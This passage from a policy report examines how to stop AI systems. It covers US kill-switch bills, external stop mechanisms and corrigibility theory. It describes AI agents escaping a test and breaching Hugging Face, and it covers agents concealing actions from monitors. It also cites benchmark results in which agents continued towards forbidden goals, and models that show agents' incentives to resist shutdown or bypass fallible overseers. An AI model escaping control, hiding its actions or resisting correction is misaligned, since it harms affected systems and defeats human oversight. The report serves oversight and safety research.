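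If a developer discovered that its model had been hiding actions from the software that monitors it, SB 1047 would have required the developer to have a working way to shut the model down that day. SB 53 gives the developer two weeks to file a report, and the office that receives the report has no power under that law to stop the model. Perez found the same gap in New York's RAISE Act, which contains a similar reporting duty. Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits, but this doesn't give anyone the power to stop a system either.

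Reporting still has some value as evidence, although a developer can comply fully with SB 53 without showing that it could stop its model. A regulator that receives several reports of models evading controls will learn something about which safeguards fail. The public will learn less, because the Californian reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the state publishes only an anonymised summary each year.

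### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US Congress that would restore the shutdown requirement nationally. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, the government had resorted to export controls in an episode that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

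Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing outputs;
- terminate users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service;
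- shut the system down.

The third capability may be the most useful in practice. If one customer's agent starts attacking a bank, the company could cut off that customer without affecting millions of others.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for cases where there is a credible risk of a serious incident. These include slowing the system down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but under the bill's text the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. The final rules could include all of these measures or little more than the four basic capabilities.

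The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would work out which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Under the bill, CISA would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

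The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
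- loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Read literally, the last category could include even an agent that books an unwanted hotel room because it misunderstood its task. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a model for such a mistake.

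In another respect the power is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Officials who learned that a model was likely to disable a hospital network the next day could not issue an order on that basis alone. They would need to find that a covered incident, such as concealment, had already taken place. The Korean trigger of imminent harm would suit this case better.

Incidents during red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, or during other structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that incident caused. The bill's text partly supports this view, since it defines red-teaming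 as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the law applies only if a company offers the system to outsiders. It is therefore uncertain at best whether the bill would apply to the Hugging Face incident, its leading example.

### Verification after an order

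A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The AI Act has no check this strong on whether a stop has been completed.

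However, the bill does not require a company to run regular tests before it receives an order. The company must "maintain" its capability, but no provision makes it run a drill or show anyone the result. Within 180 days, CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The Secretary could investigate and subpoena documents at any time, and might try to write a testing duty into the rules, but the bill requires neither.

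Suppose a company builds a good switch in March, then opens a new data centre in September without connecting the new servers to it. The switch still works for the old servers, and the company may believe that it complies. In December a serious incident occurs and the Secretary orders a shutdown, but half of the model's copies keep running. The audit will find the fault only after the emergency.

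The bill's provision on minor faults makes this weakness worse. A technical defect that leads to a violation is not treated as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that tests often and repairs what it finds. But the 30 days start only at discovery, so a company that never looks for defects risks little. Read literally, the clause might even excuse a company whose switch fails during an emergency order, as long as it repairs the switch within 30 days of discovering the fault. A short added requirement to test every quarter and report failures would remove most of this problem.

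A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeys the rules on emergency orders. At the higher maximum, a company with just enough revenue to be covered would owe $500 million, its full annual revenue, after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could refuse to comply for a whole year and owe $7.3 billion, or about 15% of its revenue. The largest developers could therefore afford to refuse, though the penalty would be substantial.

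### Progress in Congress and a rival bill

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. His position has improved, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth most senior post and will control the House next year. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes no clear consensus on which of several proposals, including the kill switch, could become law.

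The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a rival bill with sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore act before harm occurred, even if the company had not released the model. The summary does not mention a duty to build or maintain a shutdown capability.

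Lieu's bill would make companies keep a switch but let officials order its use only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act earlier but would not require companies to be able to comply. Congress could combine the two, but it would have to amend at least one of them. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, while Lieu's bill would give the power to issue orders to a different department.

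### Dangers from the switch itself

A mandatory switch can be dangerous too. An official who misreads the evidence, a disgruntled employee or a criminal with a stolen password may use it wrongly. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority, outsiders can take it over as easily as they can halt it. Stopping a system can also do damage even when the fault is real. If hospitals, banks and an electricity company all depend on one model, an hour's shutdown may cause more harm than a week of the fault.

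H.R. 9917 addresses some of this by leaving the switch with the company. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no single button, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developers' servers. An attacker who broke into the department therefore could not turn off every major model from there, though a forged order might still deceive a company. But the switch then depends on the company's cooperation, an objection raised in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill also does not require orders to be authenticated or the stop mechanism to be protected from misuse, so these points would be left to the rules or to the companies.

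The bill only partly addresses the disruption that a stop could cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what capabilities companies need, but this requirement does not extend to emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the stop would cause. SB 1047 addressed this more directly by requiring developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown, though it never took effect. A hospital would be safer under H.R. 9917 if the Secretary adopted the measure that moves dependent work to a backup, but the bill does not guarantee that the Secretary will.

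A company that thinks an order is wrong would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider it and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order, which makes sense if the danger is real, because otherwise any company could delay a stop by objecting. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. A mistaken order could keep a harmless service offline for several days, and probably much longer if the company had to wait for the court.

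The order would also have no expiry date, and the bill does not say what a company must show before it can restart. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. These limits would make it harder for a wrongful stop to become permanent through neglect, though they would not prevent the stop itself.

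## Stopping, limiting and reversing a system from outside the model

A language model produces only text, including requests for actions. When an AI agent sends an email, the model writes a request to send it, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries out the request. Perez concludes that people can halt the program by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

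A user can also tell an agent to stop, but this depends on the model, which may resist a legitimate instruction or obey one from someone without authority. Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files when told to by a stranger it mistook for its owner.

### Eight external mechanisms

A wholesaler might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The model would run on its developer's servers, and the wholesaler would run the program that connects the model to a bank account, an email account and a stock database.

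The bluntest measure is to end the processes that run the model or the program, so that no new actions follow. This stops only the known copies. Cloud software also commonly restarts a program that has stopped unexpectedly, so a halted agent may be running again a minute later. Halting an agent also doesn't cancel actions it has already set in motion, such as a payment scheduled with a bank.

The developer can instead cut off particular users while the model keeps serving everyone else, but only if it can tell the users apart. Perez reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar only foreign nationals from two models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone in June 2026 and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Cutting off users also does not stop a model that the developer's own staff are running internally.

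Throttling slows a system without stopping it. The wholesaler might limit its agent to 20 payments an hour, which gives staff time to notice a fault. But a limit on the number of payments does not prevent a single ruinous one, so the wholesaler also needs a limit on payment value. If the limits apply to each copy of the agent separately, ten copies can make 200 payments an hour.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. If the bank cancels the agent's key, the agent can still draft payments but can't make them. Staff can also withdraw only some permissions, for instance by letting the agent read bank statements but not pay anyone. Cutting off access in these ways is often the best way to stop an agent, because it is quick and leaves the rest of the business running. It works less well if several programs share one key, because cancelling the key might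 also stop the payroll, so staff may hesitate to do it.

An approval requirement can stop harm before it happens, because the program holds certain actions until a person approves them. The program has to enforce this itself. If the model is only instructed to ask first, nothing holds the action when the model fails to ask. Somebody also has to decide which actions to hold, and harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, if the agent can change a supplier's bank details without approval, the reviewer may later approve a payment to that supplier without noticing that the account has changed. Monitoring the whole series can help. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened.

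If an update caused the fault, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model or its settings. The earlier version may have the same fault, though, or a security hole that the update closed. Going back to it also doesn't reverse any mistaken payments.

A backup takes over the work while the agent is off. For the wholesaler, this might be a second model, or two clerks who use the bank's website. A second model in the same data centre may fail with the first, and clerks who haven't paid an invoice in two years may have forgotten how. Perez imagines an extreme case in which an agent that allocates electricity has cut power to the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

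Finally, staff can use logs and a clean copy of the data to work out what the agent changed and restore it. If the agent overwrote 3,000 stock records, they can load the previous night's copy and re-enter the day's genuine sales from the log. Money that has left the company is harder to recover. Perez says completed financial trades are slow and costly to unwind, and only partly reversible.

The table lists what each mechanism needs and what evidence a regulator could request.

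| Mechanism | What it needs | What a regulator could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the computation | A list of all running copies, and control of the servers | The list, compared with the bills for computing, and a timed drill |
| Cutting user access | A way to identify the users concerned | The criteria by which the company can select users, and how long a cut-off takes |
| Throttling | Limits on the number and value of actions | The limits, who can raise them, and how often the system reaches them |
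| Withdrawing credentials | A separate key for each agent | A test in which staff cancel a key and then try to use it |
| Requiring approval | A list of actions to hold | A test in which the agent attempts a listed action without approval |
| Returning to an earlier version | A stored copy and its test results | The date of the last rehearsal, and the known faults of that version |
| Switching to a backup | Another system or trained staff | Records of a day's work on the backup, and a list of what it shares with the main system |
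| Restoring data | A clean copy, and logs that the agent cannot edit | A trial restoration, with the share of records recovered |

### Why an abrupt stop can cause harm

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so cutting the power in the middle of a reaction may release what the operators wanted to contain. They therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled stop.

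With an agent, the danger lies in unfinished tasks. Suppose the wholesaler notices that its agent is paying some suppliers twice. The agent has one transfer in progress and has scheduled another 60 for midnight. If staff cancel its bank key immediately, the agent can make no new payments, but it also can't withdraw the 60 that are waiting. An orderly stop would go as follows:

1. Stop the agent from accepting new invoices.
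2. Cancel the scheduled payments.
3. Let the transfer in progress finish.
4. Cancel the key.
5. Save a record of who has received money, and give it to a clerk.

This order relies on the faulty program to cancel the payments correctly. If staff no longer trust the program at all, they should cancel the key first and ask the bank to withdraw the payments. The wholesaler therefore needs a fast stop, an orderly stop, and a rule for choosing between them.

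Some systems have to keep working to become safe. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of a self-driving car, which usually has to keep driving until it can pull over. Before the car goes into service, its makers need enough confidence that it can reach this "minimum risk state" when necessary. This is demanding because the fault that requires the stop may also affect the steering.

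A safe state requires more than an off switch. The provider has to define the state in advance, and the system needs a way to reach it that still works when other parts have failed. The system must then stay in that state until someone with authority restarts it. Li and colleagues call this persistence, and argue that a control signal is unreliable if the system can lose or bypass it. Someone also has to take over any work that can't wait.

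Regulators could ask providers to test the stop mechanism when interrupting the system is hardest, as well as when little is happening. For example, the provider of a payment agent would test stopping it partway through a payment as well as between payments.

### Stopping in time

According to the University of York's guidance, assessors of an automatic off switch should seek confidence that it can reliably detect bad behaviour and act fast enough to prevent harm. The same condition applies when a person does the stopping:

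*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(halt) < *t*(harm).

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until someone or something notices it. Decision time then runs until the responsible person chooses to stop the system, action time until that person has reached and used the control, and halting time until the system is in a safe state. Time to harm runs from the start of the fault until the harm becomes serious.

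Suppose a university uses software to score scholarship applications and installs a faulty update ten days before the rejection letters go out. Staff check a sample of scores once a week. In a second example, a wholesaler's AI agent develops a fault and sends £500 to the wrong account every two seconds. At that rate, it takes 400 seconds to lose £100,000, which the wholesaler considers a serious loss. Monitoring software runs every five minutes and alerts a manager, who needs ten minutes to decide what to do. The table gives the longest time each step would take.

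| Step | Scholarship software | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 168 hours | 300 seconds |
| Decide | 24 hours | 600 seconds |
| Act | 2 hours | 60 seconds |
| Halt | 1 hour | 30 seconds |
| Total | 195 hours | 990 seconds |
| Time to serious harm | 240 hours | 400 seconds |

The university stops its software with 45 hours to spare, even though its checks are slow and it needs a meeting to decide. The wholesaler takes 16.5 minutes and loses £247,500. A better stop button would hardly help the wholesaler, because even an instant one would save only 30 seconds.

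The wholesaler could have software pause payments without waiting for a person to decide. If the software checked the payments every minute and paused them within five seconds, the stop would take at most 65 seconds and the loss would be about £16,000. However, the software would sometimes pause legitimate payments. The wholesaler could instead limit the agent to one payment every ten seconds. A £100,000 loss would then take 2,000 seconds, and the manager, acting no faster than before, would stop the agent after a loss of £49,500.

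No off switch is fast enough to prevent harm that a system does with its first wrong action, such as leaking a medical file. The company has to prevent such actions through permissions or approval, and the speed of its off switch should not count as evidence of safety in these cases.

The times a company submits also need to reflect bad conditions. A manager who answers an alert in two minutes on a weekday afternoon may take 40 minutes at three in the morning on a public holiday, and the agent pays suppliers in both cases.

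### Agents spread across several companies

Perez points out that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator of an agentic system can each stop part of it, but none of them can stop the whole. If the developer stops serving its model to a wholesaler, the wholesaler's program may switch automatically to another company's model, as some businesses arrange in order to avoid interruptions. If the wholesaler halts its program, a freight company's agent may still arrange the deliveries that the program ordered. If the bank blocks the wholesaler's account, the program can still email suppliers to promise them money.

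Each company that runs part of an agent might truthfully tell a regulator that its own stop mechanism works. To find out whether the whole agent can be stopped, the regulator would need to follow a task from the first instruction to its last effect, then check whether anything is still running an hour after the stop. It could also ask each company to name someone who can stop its part at night.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a stop switch at every site where someone can halt an agent, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure. This would reduce the chance that one broken switch leaves the agent running. It would also create more switches for someone to misuse, so each would need its own protection.

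### Weights that users have downloaded

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these mechanisms, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the developer. The developer can take the files off its website, but this stops only new downloads from that site. It can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. It can withdraw the licence, which may deter companies concerned about legal risk, but existing copies will still run. A developer loses the same mechanisms if someone steals weights it never meant to publish.

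Hugging Face relied on this independence after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the attack data inside the company. The developer of GLM-5.2 could not have interrupted this work, but a criminal running the model on their own servers would have the same protection.

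The people running a downloaded model can still stop it, throttle it or withdraw its credentials. A cloud company that rents them the hardware can do the same, if it knows what they are running and they don't move the files elsewhere. A regulator can therefore give a hospital credit for its control over the copy it runs. A developer's claim that it can shut the model down should not count for copies it doesn't host. For those copies, the useful evidence is the results of tests the developer ran before release.

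### The stop in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The record of the July 2026 incident shows in unusual detail how long it takes to stop a system in practice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test in which the incident began, so the incident is weak evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. It is still good evidence about detection and response.

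Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the recorded activity began early on 9 July and ended on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face also revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Several of its security tools had raised alerts during the four and a half days of activity, but nobody had connected them.

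Hugging Face thus managed the stop without access to the model. But it could protect only its own systems, and OpenAI was still running agents in the same series of tests six days later.

OpenAI's later technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but the team on call advised that they did not need to stop it, so the test continued. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI stopped the agents by taking a compromised internal service offline and revoking their credentials. It made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the agents had been doing. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

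The next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI therefore traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it and a week after it ended.

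The logs helped but took work to analyze. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that a more thorough analysis recovered. A regulator who asks only whether a company keeps logs would not learn how well the company can analyze them.

Even a developer with full control of its own servers can lose track of what is running on them. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of models involved was shut down. They later found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

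Most of the delay in this case came from detecting the activity and deciding how to respond, and OpenAI has since changed how it does both. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If on-call teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt tests across the company and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

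An hour from warning to pause would have been fast enough for an intrusion that lasted four days, but far too slow for the wholesaler's payment agent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and the alert on 27 June shows that a warning does not always lead to a stop. The rule on unresolved alerts may matter more because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. Regulators could check it by requesting every alert that staff had not resolved within 30 minutes and counting how many led to a pause.

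### ControlBench

The incident is a single case, but researchers have begun to measure more systematically whether agents yield to control. In May 2026 Li and colleagues published ControlBench, a set of 900 dangerous tasks, with 150 in each of six categories that include gathering information about internal systems and getting around a policy. Each task has a goal, a restriction or other control condition, a behaviour the agent should not complete, and a criterion for judging whether the agent completed it.

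The tested agent was OpenClaw, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without additional safeguards, it failed to yield in 63% of cases. The rate was 58% with a set of publicly available safety add-ons and 59% with a stronger system that managed the agent's choice of skills and actions. Over 900 tasks, the 58% rate means about 45 fewer failures than the 567 without additional safeguards. For tasks that involved gathering internal information, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three set-ups. The agent often acknowledged a restriction or added cautious language, then continued towards the forbidden goal.

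The score's main weakness is that it combines different kinds of failure. An agent fails if it continues after a stop signal, but also if it gives usable help with a harmful request. A model that helps a burglar choose a lock pick may still stop as soon as its operator tells it to. A regulator can't tell from the overall rate of 63% how often agents ignored a stop signal, and would need separate results for the tasks that contained one. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

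The test also provides little evidence about the external mechanisms described above, because both safeguards worked through the agent's skills. Li and colleagues found that agents often treated control signals as preferences in a conversation, not as binding orders. Cancelling a bank key, by contrast, does not depend on how the agent interprets the cancellation. Li and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which every use of a tool would pass through a separate layer that can block it, but they present this as a goal for future systems and have not built or tested it.

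## Whether the model itself accepts correction and shutdown

A model's cooperation matters even when there are external controls. A model that works against its operators may interfere with those controls, and one that hides its mistakes leaves operators with no reason to use them. The evidence on whether a model will cooperate comes from mathematical proofs about idealised agents, tests of real models and developers' written commitments.

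### The conditions of corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what it takes for a system to be corrigible. It must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers;
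- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Stopping on request is therefore only part of corrigibility. An agent that pays suppliers might stop as soon as anyone tells it to, yet leave its duplicate payments out of the daily report, so that nobody knows there is a reason to stop it. It might also start a second copy of itself before it stops.

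Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being shut down or given a different goal. An agent that collects overdue invoices, for example, would collect fewer if either happened, so it has a reason to resist even without a survival instinct. Words such as "want" and "prefer" in this literature describe how a system acts and imply nothing about feelings. Soares and colleagues add that this problem arises only in a system capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or talking its programmers out of pressing it.

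Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for shutting down, creates new problems if the reward is wrong. Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by discouraging people from pressing the button, or raise it to 90% by provoking them into pressing it. Either effort reduces the task's value to 9 points. The table shows the agent's expected points.

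| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage pressing | Provoke pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by resisting shutdown if the reward for being shut down is too low, and by misbehaving until someone shuts it down if the reward is too high. It has a reason to leave the button alone only in the middle row, where the programmers have matched the reward to the value of the task. Even then, an agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken one.

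Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because a penalty gives the system a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare using such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread. They knew of no design that met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

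Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In their model, a machine aims to benefit a person but does not know how much benefit, *u*, its planned action would bring. If the action would do harm, *u* is negative. The machine has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[*u*], the average of the possible values of *u* weighted by their probabilities.
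- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and defer to the person, who allows it if *u* is positive and switches the machine off if *u* is negative. This is worth E[max(*u*, 0)].

Deferring is at least as good as either alternative, because max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm.

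Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent plans to move forty appointments. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because some patients would miss urgent treatment. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to an overseer who blocks the plan if it is harmful is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent therefore does better by leaving its off switch working.

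Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the overseer is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, so the agent would do better by bypassing the overseer.

A more confident agent tolerates fewer human mistakes before it stops deferring. If it puts the chance of harm at 5% instead of 20%, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so acting is better once *e* exceeds about 9.5%. If the agent is certain that its plan is good, any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, with a fallible human, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

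Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning is dangerous if the machine misjudges people, because its decision depends on its own estimate of *e*. Even if a hospital trained its overseers well, an agent that underestimated them would still have a reason to bypass them.

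The game also assumes that the machine's goal is the person's benefit. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a machine designed to learn what people value can still resist correction if its programmers have specified its rewards wrongly or given it a faulty model of the world. This limitation is serious because a shutdown button is meant to work after other assurances have failed. A developer who cites the off-switch game as evidence would need to show that its own model has the right goal, is suitably uncertain and judges its overseers fairly.

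### Thornley's theorems and a reply

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent can be both useful and reliably open to shutdown. He proves three theorems about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it.

The first theorem is that an agent that cares whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to get the outcome it prefers, either by preventing people from pressing the button or by getting it pressed. This assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

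The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer within each length of life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most six of these cases. For example, if it is indifferent between a long life with three facts and a short life with four, it must prefer a short life with five facts to that same long life. In the other 30 or more cases, it prefers one of the two lives, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

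The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that will give up a small gain now for a larger one later, will in some cases also give up something now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Most useful work requires patience, so there is a trade-off between usefulness and openness to shutdown.

These theorems show that an agent that never interferes with its shutdown button must break at least one of their assumptions, though not that any particular model will resist shutdown. If a developer promises such an agent, a regulator can ask which assumption it breaks. A developer might, for example, train its agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this dislike was broad and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

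Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that receives one may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between obeying a request and ignoring it. Thorstad illustrates this with a pet dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it but drops it when told to.

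The reply shows that Thornley's result depends on how an agent treats a request. But the reply works only for agents that give enough weight to people's wishes, and a regulator cannot assume that an agent will. Thorstad also addresses a narrower problem than a regulator faces. He disputes the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity because people would be unable to shut it down, and he thinks there is a large gap between obeying imperfectly and ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. An agent could heed such a warning and still keep paying invoices after a clerk tells it to stop.

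Thorstad also objects that one proposed solution, training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, reduces their performance. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid games where they collect coins. The agents did nearly as well as possible for whatever length of game they played, but they chose the length roughly at random. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that chooses each half the time collects about 50 on average, whereas an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect 100. A company might accept that loss to control a dangerous system, but probably not for software that sorts invoices.

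### Nayebi's construction

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design meant to satisfy all the shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues. He first proves that no single reward score can do so across a broad class of situations. Standard training methods merge every aim into one learned score, so they cannot guarantee that obedience will outweigh success at the task. Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

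1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The weights must be far enough apart that lower-priority scores cannot together outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose they are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to +1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the agent's total by 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in total, so waiting always scores higher.

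This guarantee is exact only if the scores are exact. In practice, a developer would have to train a model to estimate them, and the estimates would contain errors. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of the agent acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is at most *C* × *ε*. *C* depends on the weights, and *ε* is the agent's planning error plus four times its scoring error. With the weights above, and Nayebi's remaining parameter set at −0.5, *C* is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, *ε* is 0.05 and the chance of failure is at most 16%. The true chance could be far lower, but the theorem proves only the 16% limit.

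The theorem for longer tasks has a more restrictive condition. Let *γ* be the value the agent places on a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the value it places on the same reward now. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the maximum total score. One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the maximum total is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below one ninth. An agent that values later rewards so little would be a poor choice for a task of a hundred steps, so the proof is subject to the trade-off Thornley identified between patience and openness to shutdown.

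The construction also relies on people. To prove that the agent will do more good than harm, Nayebi borrows two assumptions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The first is that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they switch the agent off whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. The second is that switching it off at the start does no harm on average. Without a vigilant overseer, even a perfectly corrigible agent can do damage, for instance if a clerk approves everything it proposes. The second assumption may fail for software that ranks ambulance calls, for example, because an abrupt stop can leave callers waiting.

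Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program will eventually finish, which mathematicians have proved impossible in general. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a claim that an agent will "never" resist in any setting, and ask how many steps the developer checked and in which environments.

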